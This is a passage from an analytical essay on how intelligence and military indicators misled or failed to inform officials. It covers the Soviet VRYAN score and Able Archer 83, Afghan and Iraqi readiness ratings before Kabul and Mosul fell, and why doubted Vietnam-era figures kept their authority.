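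The exercise had new features that year. It tested new procedures for communicating the release of nuclear weapons, and in the scenario NATO forces moved through several stages of alert. The Board reports that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and that the Soviet air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions from November 4 to 10, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On November 8 or 9 Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases and check for signs of an attack.

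When Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the American air forces in Europe, learned of the increased alert, he recommended against raising American readiness in response. The Board considers this decision right but lucky, since nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that he may have prevented an accidental nuclear war. Nate Jones's *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (2008) calls the events of 1983 a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation, and Jones later wrote that the Soviets feared the exercise might be a real attack.

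Miles rejects this account. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the exercise's scenario and described it calmly, and a well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, on November 15. Several senior Soviet officials later said that they had never heard of Able Archer or that nobody had expected an attack. In September, the General Staff had readily accepted an officer's judgement that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, and Miles thinks people expecting a strike would have been unlikely to do so.

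He also argues that most accounts of a near-disaster depend on Gordievsky, and that no copy of the November telegram has turned up in the archives. The Americans detected the military alerts independently, so these objections do not rule them out. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness but considers this a normal response to a large series of NATO exercises. He adds that officers in missile bunkers heard that an attack was more likely because of the November 7 holiday marking the Soviet revolution, not because of Able Archer.

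The timing of the alert is less clear than either side suggests. Miles says it ended on November 9, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, and argues that frightened leaders would not have relaxed then. The Board says flights remained suspended until November 10 and forces returned to normal by November 11. If the Board's dates are correct, Miles's argument is much weaker.

Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study for the CIA, takes a position between the two. It considers Soviet fears closer to genuine than to propaganda. But according to Miles, Fischer also noted that documents supporting Gordievsky's claims about Able Archer were missing, and that senior Soviet officials said the exercise had never come to their leaders' attention. This seems the best reading of the evidence, because Soviet leaders could be seriously worried about American intentions in the early 1980s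 without believing, in one particular week, that an attack was coming. The Board thought the Soviets were genuinely worried by Able Archer but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

Documents from Soviet allies cannot establish what the KGB or the General Staff thought, because the KGB did not always share what it knew and its archives remain closed to most scholars. The later interviews may also be unreliable, since a retired general may not want to admit that he panicked. Still, the claim that the Soviet Union nearly launched a nuclear war requires evidence that its leaders considered doing so, and neither the alerts nor the telegram provides it.

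### Did the score drive policy?

The Board writes that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the computer model during the war scare, but the words just before that phrase are blacked out, so it may well repeat what a source claimed. Two pages later, the Board says the extent of the model's influence on the Politburo is unclear. The model apparently had no connection with military operational plans, and there was no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results.

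The report's most frightening sentence, which says that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of falling below 40, is also missing its beginning. The claim is hard to reconcile with the lack of contingency plans, because a government that intended to start a nuclear war at 40 should have been preparing for one at 45.

The best evidence for the model's influence is the order of events. Fischer reports that in early 1981 the KGB assessed world trends using a computer program developed several years earlier, and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Andropov's warning to his officers followed within months. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1988 that the model's results might have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

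But Andropov had other reasons to be pessimistic, and a low score would have confirmed what he and those around him already thought. A group of technical advisers had persuaded him that the country would keep falling behind the United States in economic power and science. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told officers in February 1981 that the economy was suffering from poor harvests, bad planning and a lack of discipline.

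The Board suspects that a computer model appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. This is a plausible guess, but Miles has found much scepticism about computers among Soviet-bloc officials. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, observed that American warning systems had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and he saw no reason to trust a Soviet system more. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

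Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project at the time of Able Archer. In October 1983 Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the central decisions had not been made. Officials were still debating which signs to include, and as late as 1986 they thought the technology needed significant improvement. This seems to contradict the Board's account that the model was working from 1979, but the documents Miles cites mostly concern a planned computer system for analysing signs of an attack. An older index of national power could have been in use while that system was unfinished. The documents are therefore better evidence against the idea that a computer raised the alarm in November 1983 than against the existence of a monthly score.

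The range of the Pershing II, one of the new American missiles, may have frightened Soviet leaders more. The Board gives it as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometres. At that range the missile could have hit Moscow, and by Soviet calculations the leaders would have had about eight minutes' warning.

Fear of having little warning of an attack also explains many Soviet military measures, even without VRYAN. Before 1980, the crews of missile submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order. The limit fell to three hours by October 1980 and to 20 minutes by the middle of the decade. An admiral worried about losing his submarines in a surprise attack would have wanted the shorter limit whether the national score was 45 or 65.

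Andropov's own opinion is unclear. A few weeks or months after telling his officers that a first strike was possible, he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted military superiority so that they could declare checkmate without fighting. Miles takes this to mean that Andropov thought American policymakers understood the risks. If so, he may have used the threat of an attack to make his officers work harder, or he may have changed his mind from one month to the next.

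The model probably reinforced a belief that Soviet leaders already held, and it may have helped the KGB justify more spying. The evidence is too weak to say that the score caused the intelligence alert, and weaker still for the claim that it nearly caused a war.

### What American analysts concluded

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of recent Soviet behaviour. "We believe strongly", they wrote, that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. The agencies treated the Soviet talk of war as propaganda, aimed partly at stopping the new missiles. They repeated their judgement in August in almost the same words.

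The analysts' confidence in this conclusion troubled the Board more than the conclusion itself. The May estimate was firm about what the Soviet leaders thought, even though it acknowledged that the agencies had inadequate information about those leaders' state of mind and had not been able to examine in detail how Moscow might have assessed recent NATO exercises.

One of its main arguments was that Soviet forces as a whole had not gone on alert. But the Americans had not seen a general Soviet alert since the Second World War, so they had little idea what one would look like. They also appear to have assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. The officers who watched the Ho Chi Minh Trail had the same problem when a convoy used a road without sensors.

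Some officials disagreed. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum listing signs of Soviet preparations, including longer military service, civil defence campaigns and the conversion of tractor factories to make tanks. Casey argued that these measures were more convincing than speeches because they were expensive and unpopular. Reagan found the list "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, doubted that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous. The Board warned against this kind of reasoning, in which an analyst assumes that an adversary thinks as he does.

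The first estimate to accept the reports about VRYAN appeared in 1988. It discussed the programme in an annex that very few people could read, while a more widely distributed estimate that year still expressed the old doubts.

Miles defends the 1984 estimate and thinks the Soviet-bloc archives support it. If he is right, the estimate was largely correct but rested on weak evidence. That would not answer the Board's complaint, because a president who reads "we believe strongly" needs to know whether the analysts have good information or are making a reasonable guess.

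### A probability and a cost for each explanation

The Board proposed a different kind of estimate for questions this important. Analysts should describe each major explanation of the evidence and give it two weights, one for how likely it is to be true and one for the harm the United States would suffer if it wrongly rejected that explanation. The probabilities could be as rough as "two to one". For the war scare, it suggested three explanations:

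- Soviet leaders had not changed their thinking and were using propaganda to slow the American military build-up.
- Factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the American threat to win a power struggle or deflect blame for the economy.
- Soviet leaders really believed that the United States was seeking superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

The numbers below are invented. Harm is on a scale from 0 to 100.

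| Explanation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Power struggle | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Genuine fear | 20% | 100 | 20 |

An analyst who had to choose one explanation would pick propaganda, but a president who saw the whole table would also look for precautions that gave up little, in case the fear was genuine. He could scale back an exercise, or tell commanders in Europe that an unusual Soviet alert could be defensive. Perroots had no such guidance in November 1983.

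The method shares a weakness with VRYAN in that its answer depends heavily on weights that somebody has to choose. With a harm of 100, genuine fear would still come first in the table if its probability were only 2 percent. Any sufficiently terrible possibility can dominate such a calculation, however unlikely. Keeping probability and harm separate at least lets a reader see that the probability is low and that the result depends on the harm. The Politburo could not have learned anything similar from a VRYAN score of 45.

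A full comparison must also include the possible harm from wrongly accepting an explanation. The Board thought the United States would have been unlikely to increase the risk of war by believing that Soviet leaders were afraid when they were not. Some American officials saw a different risk. When British diplomats raised the matter in 1984, these officials suspected them of using it to delay the new missiles and soften Reagan's language.

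In Operation RYAN, the KGB considered only one kind of mistake, which was missing an American attack. Because that would have been a catastrophe, its officers had to report every possible sign of an attack. Those in London had little reason to worry about raising a false alarm, although in a nuclear crisis one could have been just as catastrophic.

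## Readiness ratings of Iraqi and Afghan forces before Mosul and Kabul fell

While the KGB used VRYAN to measure the Soviet Union against an enemy, American officers in Iraq and Afghanistan graded allied armies that the United States was paying for and hoped to leave in charge. A readiness rating grades a military unit's ability to carry out its tasks. Governments with troops in the two countries followed these ratings because they were supposed to show when those troops could leave. Iraqi forces lost Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, to Islamic State in June 2014, and the Afghan army and police collapsed in August 2021.

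### What went into a rating

An adviser to an Afghan battalion compared the soldiers, vehicles and weapons it reported having with its authorized strength, the numbers the ministry in Kabul allowed it. For example, a battalion that reported 720 soldiers for 800 authorized posts and 45 of its 50 authorized vehicles would be at 90 percent on both counts. The adviser also recorded how many soldiers had finished their training, and then judged whether the unit could plan and fight without foreign help.

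Only the last step addressed what governments wanted to know, and it was the hardest to standardize. The percentages were easier to compare but could be irrelevant to that question. In March 2010, auditors visited the top-rated police district of Bati Kot and found that it had three capable drivers for the ten vehicles counted in its rating.

American advisers in Iraq had used a similar four-level scale, on which a top-rated unit could plan, carry out and sustain its own operations against insurgents. Stuart Bowen, the inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, told The World (2016) that the ratings in quarterly reports on Iraqi readiness sometimes swung sharply, as the Afghan ones did. In Afghanistan, the number of regional police components rated "fully capable" of training fell from five of 18 to two between one April and the following July. Police forces rarely lose an ability that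 fast, so the rating method may have changed between reports.

### Three Afghan scales

The United States and its NATO allies used three scales in succession. The third takes its name from the initials of the Afghan National Security Forces, the army and police together.

| Scale | In use | What advisers graded | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Milestones | 2005 to April 2010 | Battalions and police districts, monthly, on personnel, equipment, training and other factors | CM1, "independent operations" |
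| Commander's Unit Assessment Tool | April 2010 to July 2013 | Units, quarterly, with one overall grade and 14 component grades | "Independent", then "independent with advisors" |
| Regional ANSF Status Report | From July 2013 | Brigades and regional headquarters, monthly, with one overall grade and five categories | "Fully capable" |

The first scale relied heavily on quantities. Manning, training and equipment made up 70 percent of the measures on the police form. The rest came from 156 questions that advisers could answer with yes, no or "not observed". The form produced a grade even if advisers left many questions unanswered. A police adviser in Kunduz wrote, "If your numbers are good, the form will spit out a high CM rating," and said the result suggested far more competence than he was trying to report.

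The second scale relied more on advisers' opinions, on subjects such as leadership and logistics, and advisers had to justify each grade in writing. The third was meant to measure whether units could use their men and equipment in combat, rather than whether they had them. It also dropped the 14 component grades and most of the detail about battalions, because there were no longer enough advisers to visit the battalions.

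### The 2010 audit

The first independent review of the ratings came five years after they began, from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office Congress created to oversee reconstruction spending. For *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), SIGAR auditors visited 18 army and police units, interviewed their advisers and reviewed a year of ratings. They did not grade the units again, so the audit gives no percentage of ratings that were wrong. It instead describes patterns in the ratings and problems that some of them hid.

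A unit with the top grade, CM1, was supposed to be able to keep operating on its own. Between February 2009 and January 2010, 20 of the 51 army battalions and 22 of the 31 police districts that had held that grade fell at least one level. Some had deteriorated because trained men left and nobody trained their replacements. Others may have been no worse than before. SIGAR later learned that new advisers tended to grade units lower than their predecessors had, much as new advisers in Vietnam had often revised the hamlet grades they inherited.

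Many ratings were old. In December 2009, assessments were missing for 32 of 72 police districts, and headquarters filled the gaps with earlier ratings, sometimes for up to four months. One team of police advisers in Kabul, which had also been assigned an army battalion, sometimes telephoned its districts instead of visiting them but continued to submit ratings.

The worst case was Baghlan-e Jadid, a police district in the north. It reached CM1 in August 2008 and ten months later became the only district to "graduate", meaning all its advisers left. Nobody assessed it again, but the summary for March 2010 still listed it as CM1. When the auditors asked to visit in February 2010, American police advisers told them the district was not secure. An official at headquarters said the district was "overrun with insurgents" and its police force barely functioned.

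Afghan commanders also had a reason to avoid the top grade, CM1. Advisers brought protection, fuel, money and prestige, and a unit that graduated to CM1 lost some or all of those benefits. But American commanders needed more units at the top grade to show that the war was going well. Nobody could tell from a unit's rating which pressure had been stronger.

SIGAR found that units rated CM1 were generally more capable than those rated CM2, and so on down the scale, so an officer could sensibly have used the ratings to judge which of two neighbouring battalions needed more help. The ratings were much less suited to telling Congress how many battalions could fight alone, because at least three definitions of CM1 were in use within a few weeks of each other. One allowed for foreign air support, artillery and medical evacuation, and another did not.

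The command responsible for the ratings called the audit accurate and well informed, and had already replaced the scale. Before the audit appeared, Dawn quoted Colonel Dennis Devery, an officer who worked on the Afghan forces, as saying, "It became clear to us that the assessment wasn't giving a clear picture" of readiness.

### How the top grade changed its meaning

In March 2010, 34 army units were rated CM1. A year later, under the new scale, none of the army's 134 battalions could operate independently, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2024). The drop reflected a stricter standard or more honest ratings by advisers, not the loss of 34 capable units, and the later figure was probably more accurate.

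President Barack Obama had announced that the transfer of security to Afghan forces would begin in mid-2011. In March of that year, however, Representative Robert Andrews pointed out to General David Petraeus, the American commander, that no army or police unit had been rated "independent", and asked what to expect in the next six months.

In August the command changed the name of the top grade to "independent with advisors". Johnson and Pickup (2012), two officials of Congress's audit office, compared the definitions in their testimony *Afghanistan Security*. An "independent" unit could carry out all its missions without help from coalition forces, while one that was "independent with advisors" could carry out its mission and call for coalition forces when necessary. The minimum for personnel and equipment also fell, from 85 to 75 percent of the authorized level. By February 2012, the top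 grade included 12 battalions, and the number of police units in it had risen from zero to 39.

The Foreign Service Journal calls this a gimmick. An official quoted by The Express Tribune in July 2012 defended the new standards as "more realistic, but not less rigorous". The claim of realism has some merit, since NATO planned to keep advisers with Afghan units and it made sense to grade those units under the conditions in which they would fight. But the claim that the standards were no less rigorous is hard to accept when the minimum had dropped by ten points. The Pentagon openly told Congress that the new definitions, and the removal of some requirements for checking units, were partly responsible for the increase.

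SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) reports that the command renamed or recoloured the grades four times between April 2010 and August 2011. Command officials gave other reasons for these changes, saying that grades had become inflated and that assessors did not understand the differences between them. The audit found that the overall standards had mostly stayed the same and that some thresholds had risen. To keep the third-highest grade for training, for example, a police unit first needed more than 33 percent of its men to have had basic training, and later at least 50 percent. The changes therefore did not steadily lower the standards, but the army's totals in the top grade, which went from 34 to zero to 12, reflected changing definitions as much as changes in the forces.

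### Better percentages from fewer units

After January 2012 the definitions stayed the same for a year and a half, and the army's results improved a great deal. Over the same period the coalition was sending advisers home, so more and more units had no grade. The table shows SIGAR's counts for the first and last rounds of assessment, with percentages calculated from them.

| | January–April 2012 | April–July 2013 |
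|---|---|---|
| Army units in the top grade | 20 | 93 |
| Army units with any grade | 200 | 195 |
| Army units not assessed | 4 | 121 |
| Top grade, share of graded army units | 10% | 48% |
| Top grade, share of all army units | 10% | 29% |
| Police units in the top grade | 65 | 64 |
| Police units with any grade | 342 | 116 |
| Police units not assessed | 24 | 401 |
| Top grade, share of graded police units | 19% | 55% |
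| Top grade, share of all police units | 18% | 12% |

The number of top-rated police units fell by one, yet their share nearly tripled among graded units and fell by a third when ungraded units were included. A briefer could have reported either change, depending on the denominator.

Neither percentage is clearly the right one, because the ungraded units may have been better or worse than the rest. Advisers were supposed to move on from units that no longer needed them, which would have made the graded units weaker than the rest. If advisers had instead withdrawn from the most remote and dangerous districts, the graded units would have been the stronger ones. The increase in top-rated army units, from 20 to 93, is better evidence of progress, although the army also had more units by the end.

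The review process may also have kept grades too high. Some regional commanders reviewed assessments before approving them, to prevent reductions that advisers had not properly justified. Headquarters examined every change of grade, up or down, but lacked the staff to examine unchanged grades. It was therefore easier for a unit to keep an undeserved high grade than for a new adviser to lower it.

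According to SIGAR, senior leaders found the second scale hard to read, inconsistent and not useful, and replaced it. Lieutenant General Mark Milley, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by the time Kabul fell, replied to the audit that the final assessment also drew on other reports and commanders' own updates. This is a fair point about what generals knew, but it applies less to Congress and the public, for whom the summary grades were a main source. They lost even these grades in 2014, when the command classified the summary of the ratings. John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, wrote that the decision deeply troubled him, in a letter reproduced in emptywheel's *US Military Suddenly Decides to Classify Its Analysis of Afghan Troop Capability*.

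### Soldiers on the payroll and soldiers at the front

Every rating depended on a count of soldiers, and like the South Vietnamese rosters, these counts could include ghost soldiers, men who had died, deserted or never existed. In another version of the fraud, real soldiers gave part of their salaries to their commanders and stayed at home. Even without fraud, leave, sickness and postings to other bases could leave a unit with fewer soldiers to fight than its count showed.

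In the 2010 audit, one battalion of the Afghan army's 205th Corps had far fewer men present than assigned. It was authorized to have 796 men and had 795 assigned, or 99 percent, so it received a CM1 for personnel. Only 469 were present for duty, which is 59 percent of those assigned and would have earned it a CM3. The audit does not report how many of the missing 326 were ghosts. If 100 of the men present were cooks, clerks and guards (an invented figure), the commander could have sent about 370 to fight.

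Across the army's combat units, 74 percent of assigned soldiers were present in March 2010. An audit quoted by the American Security Project, a think tank, found that the police had between 111,774 and 125,218 members in September 2010, depending on which of the ministry's records were used.

In August 2021 the standard figure for the Afghan forces was 300,000. The same steps give a rough idea of what it might have meant:

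| Step | People |
|---|---|
| On the rolls | 300,000 |
| Present, at the army's 2010 rate of 74 percent | 222,000 |
| Soldiers rather than police, at the 2013 share of 56 percent | about 124,000 |
| Left to fight, if a third of the soldiers worked in support | about 83,000 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for 2021, because the first two percentages are years old, army attendance may not have matched police attendance, and the last step is invented. Ghosts don't have to be subtracted separately if the count of men present is accurate, because it already excludes them. If commanders reported ghosts as present, the real number was lower. By 2021 the Americans had paid for a computerized personnel and payroll system, but SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) reports that its controls did not keep fictitious records out.

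Even 83,000 is a large force, so inaccurate headcounts alone can't explain why nearly the whole country fell in ten days, though they can explain why a particular outpost was weak.

### Mosul

American troops withdrew from Iraq at the end of 2011, so their advisers were no longer living with Iraqi units and grading them when Islamic State attacked Mosul in June 2014. No American rating can have misled anybody about the garrison's condition that month. The Iraqi government had its own payroll to go by.

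On November 30, 2014, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi told parliament that an investigation had found 50,000 ghost soldiers. He had taken office less than three months earlier and had a political interest in exposing what his predecessor, Nouri al-Maliki, had tolerated. But the announcement also embarrassed an army he now commanded, which makes it more believable. The 50,000 was a national figure, published almost six months after Mosul fell, and it cannot be converted into a number for the city. If an army had 200,000 names on its payroll and 50,000 were false, a division of 10,000 would have 7,500 real soldiers on average, but some commanders steal more than others, and a division under one of them might have only half its men.

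Ghost soldiers also do not explain why most of the real garrison broke within days, after senior commanders had left the city. In August 2015, a parliamentary inquiry held about three dozen officials and officers responsible, including Maliki. It concluded that he had lacked an accurate picture of the danger because he had chosen corrupt and incompetent commanders and had not held them to account. If that is right, Maliki was misled as a result of his own appointments. The inquiry's members were politicians judging a rival, so its division of the blame deserves more caution than its account of the corruption.

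Corruption among officers probably caused both the ghost soldiers and the garrison's flight. An officer who takes money to let his men be absent is unlikely to have bought enough ammunition or earned much loyalty from those who remain. An honest report of troop strength would have shown the missing men, but not any shortage of ammunition or loyalty.

### Why the Afghan forces collapsed

Starting on August 6, 2021, the Taliban took 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces within ten days, and they entered Kabul on August 15. The next day President Joe Biden said the country's political leaders had given up and fled, and the army had collapsed, "sometimes without trying to fight", according to Task & Purpose.

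SIGAR's interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called the decision by two presidents to withdraw American troops and contractors while Afghan forces were still unable to sustain themselves the "single most important factor" in the collapse, according to VOA. Donald Trump's administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha in February 2020 that promised a complete withdrawal, and Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that he would carry it out.

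The final report describes how the decision affected Afghan soldiers. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 but far fewer after the agreement. Afghan troops had depended on these strikes to hold off large attacks. Under American pressure, the Afghan government released 5,000 Taliban prisoners, and many returned to the war. In May 2021 the United States withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft on site. *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* quotes an account that 60 percent of the American-supplied Black Hawk helicopters were grounded within months. The army also relied on aircraft to move supplies, so units on the ground ran short of ammunition, food and water.

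Sami Sadat, who had commanded the army's 215th Corps in Helmand, told SIGAR that after Doha the average soldier switched to "survival mode" and became open to deals with the Taliban. Former Afghan officers have an obvious reason to blame Washington. SIGAR relied on them more than it would have liked because the Pentagon and the State Department mostly refused to cooperate with its interim report, and the Pentagon disputed some conclusions of the final report. SIGAR also faults the Afghan side. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists chosen for their ethnicity, and on August 1 he was still presenting a plan to turn the war around in six months.

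The history of the 215th Corps is evidence against the idea that Afghans lacked the will to fight. The corps collapsed in 2015, a few months after NATO ended its combat mission, although there was no Doha agreement yet and the president had not fled. American special forces and aircraft returned and helped to restore the position. In August 2021, when the six other corps had surrendered or dissolved, the 215th was still fighting two days after Ghani left the country, and stopped only when ordered to. Its will to fight evidently changed over time, and probably depended on its commander, its supplies and what the men expected to happen next.

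Those expectations also help explain the speed of the collapse. In May 2021, 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after private negotiations. A soldier who hears that the next district has made a deal, and who has seen no aircraft for weeks, has good reason to make one too, even if his unit is at full strength. Lost air support, the Doha agreement and bad leadership are therefore only partly rival explanations, since each worsened the effects of the others. The evidence is strongest for dependence on American support, because the crisis of 2015 showed this dependence before the other causes were present.

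The ratings could not have predicted the Afghan collapse even if every adviser had graded perfectly. A unit rated "independent with advisors" had shown that it could fight when it was able to call for coalition forces. By the summer of 2021, these units had no advisers, and most had no coalition forces to call. SIGAR describes the top grade as completely disconnected from the goal of a force that could sustain itself.

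### Who had warned

Many people had warned that Afghan forces would decline if support ended. In 2014 General Joseph Dunford, who commanded the NATO-led force, told a Senate committee that Afghan forces would deteriorate after a withdrawal, and that "the only debate is the pace of that deterioration". The same year the research organization CNA warned in an assessment for the Pentagon, reported by Stars and Stripes, that without international advisers in 2015 Afghan capabilities would likely enter a "downward spiral". The Intercept (2015) quotes Sopko saying that self-sufficiency was still a long way off.

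The warnings continued until the decision to withdraw. General Austin Scott Miller, the last commander, said in March 2021 that the withdrawal could leave the Afghans without vital support. In April, American intelligence agencies concluded that a peace deal within a year was unlikely and that the Taliban were confident of winning.

It is therefore hard to argue that readiness ratings deceived the two presidents who decided to leave. The weakness of the Afghan forces was on the public record, partly because SIGAR had reported it. Biden may have discounted the warnings, or he may have believed them and decided that staying would be worse. The Taliban were threatening to resume attacks on Americans if the troops had not left by May 1, and ten more years of advice might have produced another force that could not operate on its own. The public evidence does not show whether Biden believed the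 warnings.

*What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* calls the collapse foreseeable but adds that nobody foresaw its speed. To predict the speed, officials would have needed to know how many garrisons would hold out once their neighbours had surrendered, which none of the three scales was designed to measure.

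## Why figures that people doubted kept their authority

General Momyer rejected the truck total for a campaign he admired, and Westmoreland thought South Vietnam's troop rosters were padded, but officials kept using both figures. Something similar happened in Kabul. In 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up an assessment group that combined many metrics into weighted averages. In *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO volume, Williams, Bexfield and colleagues report that the group's head was quoted as saying, "Our metrics suck."

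To explain such cases, one has to show both why the figure was wrong and why people who suspected it was wrong kept asking for it and quoting it.

### Fear of an investigation

Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and retired Marine intelligence officer, wrote the NATO volume's chapter on Vietnam. He thinks advisers hesitated to lower a hamlet's grade because a drop could bring an investigation or a reprisal. They also had too little time to grade properly. MACV expected an adviser to visit every hamlet each month if he could, and to consult two Vietnamese and two allied sources about each one. At one hamlet a day, an adviser who did nothing else could cover 30 in a month, and many had 50 or more. Connable infers that many advisers made up grades or left old ones unchanged. He thinks this would produce a slow, steady rise like the one in the national figure, which passed 90 percent by 1972.

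He concedes that he cannot prove widespread fabrication. The rise was also less steady than he suggests, since the figure fell after Tet. The Simulmatics survey had found little sign that advisers graded to please their superiors, although in 1967 few superiors paid much attention to the grades.

The evidence from later wars is more direct. Between 2009 and 2012, some officials admitted in large official meetings that they had falsified data from Iraq or Afghanistan to meet demands for numbers. But fear and overwork explain only how bad data got into the system, not why the figures kept their authority. Officials in Washington had no reason to fear a district adviser's superior, and the people at those meetings had heard the admissions themselves.

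### Figures for Congress

Governments also needed something to show the people who paid for the war. Congressman Paul McCloskey visited MACV while Westmoreland was in command and recalled that every trend in the briefing he received was favourable. He also remembered seeing a manual on handling congressional visitors, with instructions for officers to withhold facts that would make "MACV's mission more difficult". Connable takes this account from the papers of Westmoreland's lawsuit against CBS. It is the recollection of a man who had become a prominent opponent of the war, but it is consistent with the cables about the ceiling on enemy strength and with the relabelled readiness grades in Kabul.

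The need to persuade the public can explain why an official quoted a doubtful figure in a speech, but it explains less well why he put the same kind of figure in a report that the public would not see. Westmoreland's assessment for September 1967, which went to his superiors, listed 33,970 South Vietnamese troops moved by air in one region and reported that a stretch of provincial road had improved from amber to green. Neither item would have reassured many voters, and the Secretary of Defense could not tell from either whether the war was going well. Westmoreland may have wanted to impress his superiors too, or his staff may simply have reported the data it had.

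### What an average leaves out

Connable puts much of the blame on aggregation, the combining of many local reports into one figure. He argues that counterinsurgency is decentralized because each district has its own conflicts, so a central office loses the information that matters when it adds up the districts. In Vietnam, Saigon reduced about 12,000 hamlets to a single number and reported its growth in hundredths of a percentage point. Connable's 2012 book for RAND makes the argument at length, and Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) reprints a summary that criticizes overreliance on aggregated numbers.

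A review of Connable's *Embracing the Fog of War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives an example that goes further than Connable does. Roadside bombs increase in two hamlets, in one because a retreating enemy is making a last effort, and in the other because new insurgents are moving in. Even if both counts are perfect, their sum is useless because the same increase is a good sign in one hamlet and a bad sign in the other.

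Averaging cancels random errors. Suppose each adviser's grade is typically about one letter too high or too low, at random. Over 12,000 hamlets, the error in the average would be less than a hundredth of a letter. But if the advisers also share a tendency to grade a third of a letter too high, the national average will be too high by the same amount, however many hamlets it covers.

The same reviewer objects that Connable's criticism applies to any war, not only to counterinsurgency. Connable accepts that numbers worked well in the Second World War, when the goal was clear, and in narrower tasks such as finding submarines or countering roadside bombs. The hamlet data have also proved useful to scholars. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, found that killings of civilians depended on how far each side controlled the territory, as existing theories predicted.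 This suggests the grades contained real information, although advisers may have lowered a hamlet's control grade after hearing of a killing there, which would have produced some of the same pattern.

Some readers knew the caveats and relied on the figures anyway, so the loss of caveats cannot fully explain why the figures survived. Thomas Thayer, whose Pentagon office produced more than 50 analytical reports on the war, acknowledged serious problems with his data but still claimed to have found "definite" patterns in them.

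### Collecting without analysing

Daddis offers an organizational explanation. His dissertation shows that, contrary to the common account, the Army tried to measure several things besides body counts, including pacification and the training of South Vietnamese forces. As Crane summarizes the argument, the Army mistook effort for progress and became more interested in collecting data than in analysing them. HistoryNet, drawing on Daddis's book, similarly distinguishes effectiveness in combat from progress towards the war's goals. A battalion can, for example, win every fight in a province while the government there grows weaker.

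Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, is one of Daddis's examples. American aircraft brought in nearly 8,900 tons of supplies, flew more than 1,600 sorties and dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. The artillery fired more than 14,000 rounds in a single day. Major General William DePuy, who took control of the battle, found the results extremely satisfying. Most of these numbers measure what the Americans did, and none measures whether the Viet Cong had lost their political organization in the villages, which Daddis considers the source of much of their power.

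Nobody had an obvious way to measure whether Americans had won somebody over. "I wish people's ears would light up or something," one officer complained. The problem outlasted the Vietnam-era Army. Crane reports that choosing measures of progress was the hardest task for the team that began writing a new counterinsurgency manual in 2006.

Afghanistan offers the best evidence that metrics can stay compulsory long after people stop trusting them or finding them useful. In 2011 a senior assessment officer in Kabul estimated that units had to report more than 2,000 metrics. RAND researchers interviewed about 300 NATO officials who built or received assessments of the campaign, and according to Connable, none called the process useful or relevant to decisions.

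The weakness of Daddis's explanation is that the Pentagon did have good analysts. They had shown who started most of the fights and what this meant for attrition, but the strategy did not change. Crane also describes a deeper cause, the lack of a clearly stated strategy linked to political goals, which many of Kinnard's generals complained about too. If the government had not decided what would count as winning, it could not have learned from more analysis whether it was winning.

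### The lens model

In 1969 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency received a study of how people misread indicators, *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators* (Webb, 1969). Webb suggested that correcting how people used the data might help more than improving the data.

He based his account on the "lens model", which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had developed to study vision. A true condition, A, cannot be seen directly. It produces indicators, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and an observer combines them into an estimate, a. Each indicator has two weights:

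- its true weight, which is how closely it is associated with A
- its perceived weight, which is how much it counts in the observer's estimate

The validity of the estimate depends on how closely the observer's weights for the indicators match the true ones, and on whether the observer allows for indicators that move together.

Webb thought that in practice an observer compares all the indicators with a few "templates", patterns he has learned to associate with each possible situation, and chooses the closest match. Two people with the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions. In late 1967, MACV and Bob Layton's group in Saigon both believed that enemy losses were heavy, but only Layton's group took them as a reason to expect a general offensive. A more accurate body count would not have settled this disagreement.

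Webb's main prediction was that errors would be "conservative", meaning slow to change. People fit new information to what they have already seen, what they expect and what they have said in public. Tired people see things more simply and hold on to familiar views, and experienced observers may stop noticing signs that would alarm a newcomer. This usually does little harm, because most months resemble the one before. It does the most harm when conditions change quickly, which is when indicators are most valuable.

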